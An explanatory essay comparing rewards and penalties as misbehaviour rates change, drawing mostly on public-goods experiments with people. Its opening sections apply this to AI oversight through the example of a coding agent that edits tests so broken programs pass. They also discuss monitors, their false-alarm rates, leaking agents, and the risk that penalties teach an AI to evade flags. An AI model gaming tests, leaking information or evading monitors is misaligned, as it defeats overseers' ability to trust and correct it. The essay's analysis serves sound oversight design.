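# Choosing between rewards and penalties in AI oversight as the rate of misbehaviour changes

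## What a change in the rate of misbehaviour does to rewards and penalties

An overseer is whoever sets and applies the incentives that shape other agents' behaviour. It can be a training team, an auditor, an institution or a platform, and the agents can be people or AI systems. A reward raises an agent's payoff, or its training score, after behaviour the overseer wants. A penalty, which experimenters who work with people usually call punishment, lowers the payoff or score after behaviour the overseer does not want. Whether rewards or penalties work better depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of agents that misbehave or of episodes that include misbehaviour.

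Suppose a team is training a coding agent to repair faulty programs, and each attempted repair is one episode. Early in training, the agent edits the tests that check the program and leaves the fault in place in 90% of episodes. A few weeks later, it does this in 5% of episodes. The team has rewarded honest repairs and penalised edited tests throughout. Should it keep doing both, in the same amounts?

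To answer, the team first needs to know the rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke failures. A monitor is a person, program or model that flags suspected misbehaviour, and it can have several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on the model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and, finally, people who respond.

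### The public-goods game

Much of the evidence on how people respond to rewards and penalties comes from the public-goods game. Each player starts with some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write a player's payoff for one round as

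payoff = *y* − *g* + *a* × (everyone's contributions added together)

Here *y* is the number of tokens the player starts with, *g* is the number the player gives, and *a* is what each token in the pot returns to every player. The game is a dilemma because *a* is less than 1, so a player who gives a token gets back less than a token, but *a* times the number of players is more than 1, so the group gains from every token given.

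Fehr and Gächter used groups of four, gave each player 20 tokens, and returned 0.4 tokens to every player for each token in the pot. If all four players give everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps the 20 tokens while the other three give all of theirs, the pot holds 60 and each player gets 0.4 × 60 = 24 from it. The free-rider (the player who takes a share without contributing) then earns 20 + 24 = 44, and the three cooperators earn 24 each. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 20.

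A player who gives all 20 tokens gets 8 back and ends up 12 tokens worse off than a player who keeps them, whether the other three give everything or nothing. A reward for giving or a penalty for withholding worth slightly more than 12 tokens is therefore enough to make giving the better choice. The number of players who cooperate affects how many must receive the incentive, but not how large it must be for each player.

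### Who receives the incentive

In *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, the sociologist Pamela Oliver (1980) models a person who weighs the expected payoff from cooperating against the expected payoff from not cooperating. Selective incentives, a term from the economist Mancur Olson, are benefits or harms that an individual receives depending on whether they contributed to a common effort. Let *R* be the value of the reward for cooperating and *N* the value of the punishment for failing to. Cooperation is rational when *R* + *N* is larger than the cost of cooperating minus whatever the person gains from their own contribution. In Fehr and Gächter's game that difference is 12 tokens. Only the sum of *R* and *N* matters, so a reward of 13 and a punishment of 13 give the person the same incentive to cooperate.

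Rewards and penalties are very different for whoever supplies them, because rewards go to the people who cooperate and penalties go to the people who don't. If *k* out of *n* people cooperate and each reward or penalty has size *M*, rewards cost *Mk* in total and penalties cost *M*(*n* − *k*). Rewards are therefore cheaper when less than half the group cooperates, penalties are cheaper when more than half does, and the two cost the same at exactly half.

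For an overseer with 1,000 episodes and an incentive worth 2 units, the bill looks like this:

| Episodes that comply | Cost of rewarding every compliant episode | Cost of penalising every violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 1,800 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 1,900 | 100 |

The coding agent's training team starts in the top row and ends in the bottom one. If the team relies on rewards and they work, the total it gives out rises from 200 to 1,900 as the agent improves. With penalties, the total falls from 1,800 to 100. This is the reasoning behind policies that begin with rewards and switch to penalties once most agents comply.

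Oliver's examples are near the two extremes of participation. A charity needs only a few large donors, so it can reward them by printing their names in a newspaper. A strike needs nearly every worker, and immunisation against an epidemic needs nearly every child, so both tend to rely on sanctions against the holdouts. These sanctions are workable because the holdouts are few; no authority could fine most of the population. When about half the group cooperates, rewards and sanctions both take a lot of resources, so Oliver expected organisers to find that level of participation hard to produce.

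At full compliance, the only cost of penalties is the cost of threatening them. Oliver also counted the cost of detecting violators, which does not fall in the same way. If checking an episode costs half a unit, checking all 1,000 costs 500. At 95% compliance, that is five times the cost of the penalties themselves. An overseer who can tolerate a few violations may reasonably stop checking. Violations then become more common, checking becomes worthwhile again, and enforcement goes in cycles. Oliver saw this pattern in law enforcement and school immunisation.

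The line between rewards and penalties also blurs when nearly everyone in a group receives a reward, because people come to expect it and the few who miss out feel punished. A bonus that 95% of employees get is in practice a fine on the other 5%, except that the employer has to pay the bonus to the 95%.

### What "cost" means when the reward is a number

Oliver's model assumes that the supplier gives away something of value each time, but some incentives don't work like that. A concert at a rally costs the organisers about the same whether a hundred people come or a thousand, a property economists call jointness of supply. A training score is an extreme case, because a program can add 2 points to 950 episodes as easily as to 50. If the 1,900 units in the table were only points, the training team could ignore them.

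Reviewing episodes still takes time. The team should confirm that the repair was honest before rewarding an episode, and that the agent improperly edited a test before penalising one. If a person needs five minutes per episode, checking 950 candidates for a reward takes about 79 hours and checking 50 candidates for a penalty takes a little over four. Oliver's arithmetic applies here almost unchanged, with hours in place of units. But the shorter time is possible only if somebody has already found the 50 violations among the 1,000 episodes. Without a monitor, reviewers would have to read all 1,000, and the advantage of penalties at a low base rate would disappear.

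Rewards and penalties can also distort behaviour. A score changes what the learner does next, so a badly aimed score does damage that a badly aimed cash payment might not. If the team adds points whenever the agent leaves the tests alone, the agent may learn to collect them by doing nothing at all. With a penalty for any change to a test file, the agent may learn not to fix a broken test.

Rewards and penalties can also affect behaviour that the team wasn't trying to change. Among people, Oliver worried mainly about hostility, since a punished group member may become harder to work with or may retaliate. With an AI system, the more obvious worry is that penalising it whenever a monitor flags it will teach it to avoid being flagged without behaving any better. Part of OpenAI's account covers how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitor.

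These drawbacks have no natural common scale, so a training team cannot choose between rewards and penalties using only a table like the one above. The table does show how many episodes each incentive applies to and how often it applies to the wrong ones.

### How often a flag is wrong

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* is one of several recent works that borrow their vocabulary for a monitor's mistakes from statistics.

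That 2026 paper distinguishes false alarms (also called false positives), which are flags on safe sequences, from missed detections, which are unsafe sequences that get no flag. Of the two errors, false alarms matter more for penalties.

Take a monitor that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable episodes. Write *b* for the base rate of violations. The share of its flags that are right is

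0.95*b* ÷ (0.95*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*))

Suppose 20% of 100,000 episodes are violations. The monitor flags 19,000 of the 20,000 violations and 800 of the 80,000 acceptable episodes, so about 96% of its flags are right. If only 0.1% of the episodes are violations, it flags 95 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable episodes, so about 9% of its flags are right. The monitor's error rates are the same in both cases, and the number of wrong flags changes little. Most flags are wrong in the second case because there are far fewer violations to catch.

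People tend to overlook this, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applies it to computer security, using the example of a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that a security officer would keep investigating alarms that were mostly false. The evidence came from studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run the experiment for computer intrusions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

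The same thing happens with monitors for AI agents. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe on agents running on the language model Qwen3-32B, some of which leaked information and some of which refused to. The probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused. Only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks, so it raised roughly a hundred wrong flags alongside the 31 right ones. A stricter threshold cut the flags in refusing episodes to 0.1% of calls, but it caught only 21% of the leaks. A wrong flag that sends one call to a reviewer takes up some reading time, but one that halts the episode or triggers a penalty stops or penalises an agent that refused to leak.

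The problem can be hard to see in published test results, because researchers who build a test set need plenty of violations to study. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a benchmark whose main set, about users who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, has 582 harmful transcripts and 583 harmless ones. Knowing that real misuse is much rarer, Pramod and colleagues avoid measures that shift with the share of harmful transcripts, and report how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless ones. If a monitor caught all misuse and flagged 10% of harmless transcripts, 91% of its flags would be correct on that evenly split set, but only 1% would be correct if one transcript in a thousand were harmful.

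An overseer who uses the raw flag rate as an estimate of the base rate will also be wrong. If the true rate is 0.1%, a monitor that catches 95% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of good episodes will flag about 1.1% of all episodes, eleven times the true rate. The overseer can correct for this by subtracting 1 percentage point from the flag rate and dividing by 0.94, but only if the monitor's two rates are accurate. When misbehaviour is this rare, a small error in the 1% figure causes a large relative error in the estimate.

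Rewards have an error problem as well, and it runs the other way. Suppose the training team penalises every flagged episode and rewards every unflagged one, with no human review. With the same monitor, the mistakes come out as follows:

| Episodes that are violations | Penalties that hit acceptable behaviour | Rewards that go to violations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 31% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.3% |
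| 0.1% | 91% | under 0.01% |

When the coding agent edits tests in 90% of episodes, almost every penalty is deserved, but nearly a third of the rewards go to violations that the monitor missed. At 5%, almost all the rewards are deserved, but one penalty in six is not. An overseer saves money by rewarding compliance when it is rare or penalising violations when they are rare, but rare behaviour is hard to identify accurately, so these are also the rewards and penalties that the monitor is most likely to misdirect. The overseer can spend the savings on careful review of the few cases involved, and probably should.

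### Penalties that agents foresee and penalties they experience

A monitor whose flags are mostly wrong can still deter. If every flag carries a penalty of 2 units, an agent that works out the consequences before it acts expects to lose 0.95 × 2 = 1.90 units by violating the rules and 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 units by complying. The difference of 1.88 units does not depend on how many other agents misbehave, so the threat is as strong at a base rate of 0.1% as at 20%. The threat weakens if reviewers get tired of false alarms and stop responding. If they act on only one flag in ten, the difference drops to about 0.19 units.

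For an agent like this, a penalty can work even if no one ever applies it. In Oliver's limiting case of full cooperation, the punishment goes unused because everyone expects to be punished if they don't cooperate. Fehr and Gächter explain the effect of punishment in their experiments similarly, saying that potential free-riders face a "credible threat".

A trial-and-error learner changes its behaviour only in response to scores it has actually received, so a penalty for something it has never tried has no effect on it. Over 1,000 episodes, the monitor would correctly penalise the coding agent for editing tests 855 times at a 90% rate of violations and about 48 times at 5%. At 0.1% it would do so about once, with a 39% chance of not doing so at all, and it would also penalise about ten acceptable repairs by mistake. Needing few penalties at high compliance is purely an advantage when agents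 foresee the penalty, but it leaves a trial-and-error learner with very few deserved penalties to learn from. Similarly, a learner that almost never complies has very few rewards to learn from. How much a single rare score changes the learner's behaviour depends on how the training algorithm weights it.

Language models partly fit both descriptions. During training, scores change a model much as they would change any trial-and-error learner. But a trained model can also read in its instructions that an action will end the session, and it may avoid that action even if that has never happened to it. Experiments are needed to find out how far models do this, and the answer could well differ between models.

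In Oliver's equations, a reward and a punishment of equal size have equal effects on a rational person's decision. But in a footnote, Oliver cited reviews of laboratory and therapeutic work in which rewards generally changed people's behaviour more effectively than punishments did.

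## Rewards and penalties between players in public-goods experiments

Experimenters can test whether equal rewards and punishments work equally well by adding a second stage to the public-goods game. After seeing what everyone gave, each player can spend their own money to raise or lower another player's earnings. The experiments test how people react to these peer sanctions and, because using them is voluntary, whether anyone will keep paying for them.

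People discussing the results often confuse which incentive raises contributions more with which leaves the group richer after everyone has paid for the incentives. Paying for the incentives can leave a group poorer even if its members contribute more.

### What happens without sanctions

In the basic game, free-riding becomes more common as the rounds go by. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments in which players started by giving 40 to 60% of their tokens on average. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players gave nothing.

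In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) trace the decline in contributions to what they call imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people are willing to give if others do, but want to give slightly less than the others. If every player gives 90% of the previous round's average, a group that starts at 10 tokens each falls to about 3.5 after ten more rounds, even though nobody has become more selfish.

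In the basic game, a cooperator can respond to a free-rider only by giving less to the pot, which hurts the other cooperators as much as the free-rider.

### Adding punishment

In Fehr and Gächter's main experiment, 112 students at the University of Zurich played ten rounds of the public-goods game with punishment and ten without. Some played the rounds with punishment first, and others played them second. Forty students stayed in the same group of four throughout, while the computer drew new groups for the other 72 every round.

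To punish someone, a player bought points. Each point took away 10% of what the target had earned from the first stage of that round. One point cost 1 token and two cost 2, but the total then rose more steeply, to 9 tokens for five points and 30 for ten.

Small punishments therefore cost very little relative to the losses they caused. A free-rider in a group with three cooperators earns 44 tokens. If each cooperator buys one punishment point, they spend 3 tokens in total and the free-rider loses 30% of 44, or 13.2. That is slightly more than the 12 tokens a player saves by keeping everything, so the free-rider would have done better to contribute.

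Contributions, out of a possible 20 tokens, came out like this:

| | Average, no punishment | Average, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Punishment more than doubled contributions in both settings, but only the stable groups got close to full cooperation. In their last round with punishment, 82.5% of players contributed their full endowment. When the same people played without punishment, 53% contributed nothing in the last round.

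Players mostly punished free-riders, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the stable groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. Fehr and Gächter counted 125 cases in the stable groups in which a player who had held something back was punished, and in 89% of them that player gave more in the next round. The average increase was 4.6 tokens. Players also punished some people who had given more than average, which is rare in some countries and common in others.

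In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published a second experiment, in which players knew they would never meet the same person twice. A player who punished a free-rider could expect no benefit, since only strangers would gain if the free-rider later contributed more. Players punished free-riders anyway, and contributions rose again.

### Whether the threat is enough

As contributions rise, players have fewer free-riders to punish, and Fehr and Gächter saw much more punishment in the early rounds than in the later ones. The decline fits Oliver's prediction that punishment costs little when compliance is high. It doesn't prove that the threat of punishment keeps contributions up, because players might have got used to giving.

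The timing of the changes is better evidence. Six of the stable groups played ten rounds without punishment before it was allowed. Contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, and all six groups gave more in that round than they had at the start of the experiment. Players choose their contributions before anyone can punish, so the jump must have come from what they expected. In the groups that started with punishment and then lost it, contributions dropped immediately.

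In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, players did not see any punishment until the end of the session, so they could not learn from fines during play. They still kept contributing, perhaps because they correctly guessed that others were punishing the shirkers. The paper concludes that fear of punishment can be as effective as punishment itself.

The people in these experiments could clearly foresee a penalty, and most had presumably dealt with angry colleagues and unpaid fines long before the experiment. A trial-and-error learner would have had nothing to react to in the version where penalties were hidden.

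A threat of punishment also needs somebody who would carry it out. A player who cared only about money would never pay to punish in the last round, when there is nothing left to gain. If everyone were like that, and everyone knew it, the threat would not be credible even in the first round, but it works because enough people will punish at a loss.

### Rewards that only move money around

Punishment looks good in these experiments partly because they compare it with having no incentive at all. *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007) compared punishments with rewards. The study divided Indiana University students into 36 groups of four, with nine groups in each of four conditions. Every group played ten ordinary rounds, then ten more in which players could punish, reward, do both, or do neither, depending on the condition.

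In each round a player had six tokens, worth 10 cents each if kept. A token put in the pot paid 5 cents to each of the four players. In the later rounds, players who could punish or reward got six more tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. A token spent on punishment took 10 cents from its target, and a token spent on a reward gave its target 10 cents, so punishing or rewarding cost a player as much as the target lost or gained. Players could not tell who had rewarded or punished them. The screen listed the other players in a new random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation.

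The group-by-group figures that Sefton and colleagues published give these contributions, as a share of the tokens available:

| | First of the ten later rounds | Average over the ten | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | 43% | 31% |
| Punishment only | 51% | 59% | 51% |
| Rewards only | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| Both | 61% | 73% | 64% |

Averaged over the ten rounds, rewards and punishments did equally well. In the last round, the groups with rewards gave far less than the groups with punishments, and even less than the groups with no incentives, so it matters which figure is quoted. With only nine groups per condition, some of these gaps could be luck. On the ten-round average, only the groups with both incentives gave clearly more than the groups with neither.

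Contributions fell in the reward groups after players had stopped paying for rewards. Players spent 41% of their second-stage tokens on rewards in the first of the ten rounds and 3% in the last. Spending on punishment fell too, but only from 31% to 16%. One possible reason, based on Oliver's model, is that a threat that works costs nothing, while players have to keep paying for rewards that work.

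Rewards had a stronger effect than punishments on the players who received them. Sefton and colleagues estimate that a player who received one token of reward contributed about one token more in the next round, while a token of punishment added only about a tenth of a token. But players lost interest in giving rewards sooner than in punishing.

Several things explain why they did. Rewards were anonymous gifts that recipients could never reciprocate, and everyone knew which round would be the last. Those who contributed most also tended to give most of the rewards, so they paid for both. Players also seemed unsure whom to reward. Punishments grew with the size of a player's shortfall, but someone who contributed far more than the others got no more in rewards than someone who contributed slightly more.

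### Rewards that create something, between players who remember

Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, changed most of these conditions. Their 192 participants played Fehr and Gächter's basic game for 50 rounds without knowing when it would end. Each player kept the same identifying number on the screen throughout, so everyone could see who had rewarded or punished them and respond in kind.

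The incentives also differed in size. A player could pay 4 units to give another player 12 or take 12 away. Ten groups could only punish, eleven could only reward, eleven could do both, and sixteen control groups could do neither.

Contributions declined in the control groups and stayed high in the other three conditions, with no significant difference between rewards and punishments. Over the 50 rounds, punishment became rarer as the groups settled down, while rewarding became more common. In Sefton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, rewarding had almost stopped.

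Seven of the ten groups with punishment reached full contributions by punishing in the first few rounds, or in short bursts when free-riding reappeared. An eighth did so with only five punishments in the whole game, which cost the punishers 20 units. The other two punished a lot and never reached full contributions. Of the eleven groups with rewards, eight reached full contributions, two stayed at middling levels and one failed.

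When two players reward each other, each pays 4 units and receives 12. If all four players in a group reward each other, the group pays 48 units per round, or 2,400 over the game, which is an extreme case of Oliver's argument against rewards at high compliance. But the players receive 7,200 units in return, so they have no reason to stop.

This also means that players can profit from rewarding each other however much is in the pot. In the one reward group where contributions collapsed, three of the six pairs of players carried on exchanging rewards. In the other groups, rewards mostly stayed tied to contributions, and players who gave less than their group's average were less likely to get a reward. Losing a reward worth 12 units hurts about as much as a fine, and Rand and colleagues suggest that people may mainly punish each other by withholding something pleasant.

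Rand and colleagues attribute the success of rewards to repeated interactions between people who can recognise each other, and they note that earlier experiments without this had found rewards largely ineffective. They may well be right, but their experiment differed from Sefton and colleagues' in several ways: players kept their identities, nobody knew when the game would end, the game lasted five times as long, and a reward gave the recipient three times what it cost the giver. Comparing the two experiments therefore can't separate the effects of these differences.

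### Using both together

In Sefton and colleagues' experiment, the groups that could use both rewards and punishment contributed most. At first they spent 42% of their second-stage tokens on rewards and 8% on punishment, but by the last round they were spending 8% on rewards and 10% on punishment. Contributions in that round averaged 64%, compared with 20% in the groups that had only rewards. The possibility of punishment seems to have kept contributions up after players had mostly stopped rewarding each other.

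Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund (2003) had found something similar in a two-player game. One player made an offer, and the other could then pay to reward a generous offer or punish a mean one. Offers were most generous when the responder could do both.

Rand and colleagues, by contrast, found that groups with both options contributed no more than groups with only one. Eight of the eleven groups with both options reached full contributions while using punishment 5% of the time or less. Contributions were higher in groups that rewarded good contributors more often, but not in groups that punished poor contributors more often.

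That last comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters did not assign groups to reward more or punish more, so groups with more cooperative members might have rewarded more anyway. Rand and colleagues checked for this by controlling for each group's first-round contributions. The link with rewards remained, but the check used data from about ten groups.

These results may not conflict. Most of Rand and colleagues' groups reached full contributions with a single incentive, so a second one could add little. In Sefton and colleagues' experiment, players with either incentive alone kept about 40% of the tokens out of the pot. Punishment could also add more there, because rewards died away by themselves.

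### The average over many experiments

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) pooled 187 effects, 154 for punishment and 33 for rewards, from 76 papers on public-goods games and similar dilemmas. It measures each effect as *d*, the difference in average cooperation with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much cooperation varies within each condition. A *d* of 0.5 means that the incentive raised cooperation by half a standard deviation.

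| Experiments included | Punishment (*d*) | Reward (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| One round only | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Giver pays for the incentive | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Incentive is free to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Other players give it | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Experimenter or a central system gives it | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Both incentives clearly increase cooperation. Punishment had the larger average effect, but the difference from rewards was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). Balliet and colleagues call the two effects statistically equivalent. That slightly overstates the result, because failing to find a difference with so few reward experiments doesn't show that none exists.

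Part of the gap seems to exist because a larger share of the reward experiments had only one round, and both incentives do much better over repeated rounds. If researchers had tested rewards in the same mix of single and repeated games as punishment, the average for rewards would have been roughly 0.62 instead of 0.51.

Whether groups stayed together mattered more than whether they used rewards or punishments. In experiments modelled on Fehr and Gächter's, punishment had an effect of 1.02 when groups stayed together and 0.37 when they changed every round. Incentives also worked better when the giver had to pay. Balliet and colleagues suggest that people who give up money to reward or punish appear to care about the group, and that others respond to this. Givers who paid were nearly always fellow players, while free incentives nearly always came from the experimenter, so it is hard to tell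 whether the cost or the source made the difference. When Balliet and colleagues included both in one statistical model, cost still mattered but the source did not.

Evidence conflicts on whether stronger punishment works better. Balliet and colleagues found no sign that it does, with effects of 0.87 when one unit of spending destroyed one unit of earnings and 0.84 when it destroyed three. However, only five effects had the one-to-one ratio, and they came from different laboratories using different games. Sefton and colleagues report a direct comparison that Gächter described to them, in which contributions drifted slightly downward at one to one but rose to nearly 100% at three to one. This comparison is more convincing, even at second hand, because it tests both ratios within one research programme.

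Balliet and colleagues left conditions in which players could use rewards and punishments together out of their averages. They also didn't test whether either incentive works better when free-riding is common to begin with, so the evidence on changing rates of free-riding comes from round-by-round results in individual experiments.

### Which leaves the group richer

Punishment can raise contributions and still lower a group's earnings, because both the punisher and the punished player lose money. In Sefton and colleagues' experiment, each token moved into the pot made the group 10 cents richer overall, and each token spent on punishment made it 20 cents poorer. Each punishment token therefore had to lead to two extra tokens of contributions for the group to break even. The groups with punishment spent about 1.5 tokens per player per round on it and contributed only about 1 token more than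 the groups without incentives.

Their earnings, as a share of the most they could have earned, were as follows:

| | First of the ten later rounds | Average over the ten | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84% | 81% | 77% |
| Punishment only | 63% | 70% | 73% |
| Rewards only | 87% | 86% | 73% |
| Both | 81% | 87% | 81% |

Rewards and punishments raised average contributions by the same amount, but groups with rewards kept 86% of their possible earnings, while those with punishment kept 70%. Groups that could punish earned less on average than groups with no incentives, and they had not quite caught up by the last round.

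Groups varied widely around these averages. One group gave almost everything, hardly punished anyone and earned 99% of the maximum. Another kept punishing, spending nearly two-thirds of its second-stage tokens on it, but got little cooperation and earned only 40% of the maximum. Both groups played under the same rules and faced the same threat of punishment.

Punishment does better in longer games, because the losses come early and the gains continue. In Fehr and Gächter's game, the group loses 5.4 tokens, including the punisher's fee, for each punishment point against a free-rider with 44 tokens. The group gains 0.6 tokens for each extra token contributed, so the free-rider has to contribute nine more, in one round or over several, to make up the loss. Groups that kept the same members earned less with punishment than without it for the first three rounds and more from the fourth onward,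 ending about 20% ahead. Groups whose members changed every round earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds, ending about 10% ahead.

Rand and colleagues' game lasted 50 rounds, which gave punishment plenty of time to recover its cost. In the second half, groups that could only punish earned more than the control groups, and groups that could reward earned more still. Even the lowest-earning group with rewards finished ahead of the highest-earning group that could only punish.

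But the experiment's design explains much of that result. A player in a fully cooperative group earned 32 units per round from the pot and could gain another 24 by exchanging rewards with three others, while punishment could add nothing. When Rand and colleagues compared each group's earnings with the most it could have earned under its own rules, rewards and punishments did about equally well.

Rewards therefore make a group richer only if they create something of value. A neighbour who helps someone move a heavy sofa may save them far more effort than the neighbour spends, and Rand and colleagues had this kind of exchange in mind. An institution that pays bonuses out of a fixed budget only transfers money, as Sefton and colleagues' players did. This can still leave a group better off than punishment would, because a transfer doesn't destroy anything, but the institution has to keep finding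 the money.

Groups may also get more out of punishment when they choose the system themselves than when someone imposes it. Balliet and colleagues cite work by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) as evidence for this.

All of these calculations assume that the damage from a punishment ends with the round. A player who loses most of their earnings in round one still starts round two with a full set of tokens. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) point out that the damage often lasts longer outside experiments, using the example of hunters who punish a lazy companion. The punishment leaves both sides with less energy for the next day's hunt, so they may catch less, eat less and be weaker again the day after. Since groups punish most heavily at the beginning, when free-riding is common, early losses that carry over could cancel the later gains. However, if hunters avoid punishing altogether to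 save their strength, cooperation may break down.

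## Antisocial punishment and other side effects among people

Punishment can also fail because players are free to punish anyone, including those who contribute the most. Researchers call punishment antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. Early experimenters, who worked mostly in the United States and Western Europe, saw little antisocial punishment and largely ignored it.

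### The same game in sixteen cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the public-goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston and Melbourne to Minsk and Muscat. They used only students so that players would be similar in age and social background, making it more likely that any differences between cities came from the societies. The rules were close to those for Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, except that each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Players never learned who had punished them.

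Herrmann and colleagues sorted the punishments by how much the target had given compared with the punisher. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had given at least 11 tokens less than they had, and 0.96 punishing someone who had given up to 10 less. They spent very little punishing anyone who had given as much as they had or more. In some other cities, players punished such people as harshly as they punished free-riders. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) put the antisocial share of punishment in these experiments at 6% in Melbourne and 48% in Muscat. The cities differed much less in how harshly players punished free-riders.

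The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in the four cities with the most antisocial punishment and then in the four with the least.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

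In the first four cities, contributions averaged 8.4 tokens without punishment and about 8.6 with it. In the last four, they rose from 7.8 to 16.0. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five.

Punishment deters free-riding only if contributing makes punishment less likely or less severe. Suppose free-riders, who save 12 tokens by keeping everything, expect to lose 15 to punishment and contributors expect to lose 2. The difference is 13, so contributing leaves people better off. If contributors expect to lose 10, the difference is only 5 and free-riding becomes the better choice, even though free-riders lose as much as before. Consistent with this, the more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its free-riders raised their contributions after being punished, with a rank correlation of −0.87 (on a scale where −1 means the two rankings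 are exact opposites). Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people in some places may feel less ashamed when others punish them.

Herrmann and colleagues used two national measures to see what distinguished the societies. One came from surveys asking how far people would excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and the other rated the rule of law. Students punished cooperators more in countries where people excused these offences more readily and where the rule of law was weaker. Each measure predicted antisocial punishment even after they controlled for the other.

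But these comparisons cover a small number of countries that differ in many other ways, and antisocial punishment was also related to how individualistic a society is. The economist Herbert Gintis proposed a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China scores poorly on democratic freedoms and still had relatively little antisocial punishment.

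### Revenge, rivalry and inattention

Revenge is the most obvious motive. A free-rider who loses money to punishment can guess that a high contributor was responsible and punish high contributors in the next round. Herrmann and colleagues found that players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. The pattern was clear in seven cities, weak in two, and indistinguishable from chance in the other seven.

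Rivalry may also explain antisocial punishment. Someone who spends one token to take three from another player gains two tokens relative to that player. Kuběna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that varied this ratio. When punishing a cooperator took 3.3 times as much from the target as it cost the punisher, free-riders spent 46% of their punishment money on cooperators. When the punisher lost as much as the target, nobody punished a cooperator.

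Rivalry doesn't fully explain whom players punish, though. In Kuběna and colleagues' own experiment, which used groups of twelve, the highest contributors received about twice as much punishment as other above-median contributors, and the punishers were low contributors. Since everyone gets the same share of the pot, the highest contributor has the least money left, so a player who wanted to get ahead would do better to punish a fellow free-rider. Resentment of people who make others look selfish, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation, fits this pattern better. It may matter mainly in large groups, because Herrmann and colleagues, who used smaller groups, found that in most cities antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose.

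Some antisocial punishment may involve little thought. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Cognitive Load on Cooperation and Antisocial Punishment*, asked students to remember a number while they played ten rounds in pairs. Students with a three-digit number punished antisocially in 0.97 rounds on average, while those with an eight-digit number, who had less attention to spare, did so in 2.63. Punishment of free-riders hardly changed, from 1.55 rounds to 1.89.

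### An experiment that set the share of cooperators

Another explanation is that people punish whoever departs from what most others do. If people punish mainly to enforce conformity, who gets punished should depend on the base rate of cooperation. They should punish free-riders when cooperation is common and cooperators when it is rare.

Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, tested this by setting the base rate themselves. Their 544 online participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gains 10 points, and if both defect, neither gains any. If only one defects, the defector gains 20 and the cooperator loses 10. Participants played 25 scored rounds, each with a new partner, and after each round could give up 1, 2 or 3 points to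 take 10, 20 or 30 from that partner. A computer program made the partners' choices. Partners cooperated 60% of the time for about half the participants and 40% for the rest. Participants knew beforehand which behaviour would be more common.

Some people punish now and then whatever their partner does. Philippsen and colleagues estimated this general tendency, *b*, from rounds in which both players had cooperated and nobody had an obvious reason to punish. They then assumed that a defector punishes a cooperator with probability

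*P* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

where *P* is the antisocial part. If people punish 5% of partners after mutual cooperation and 14.5% after defecting against a cooperator, *P* is 10%. The same method gives separate estimates for cooperators who punish defectors and for defectors who punish other defectors.

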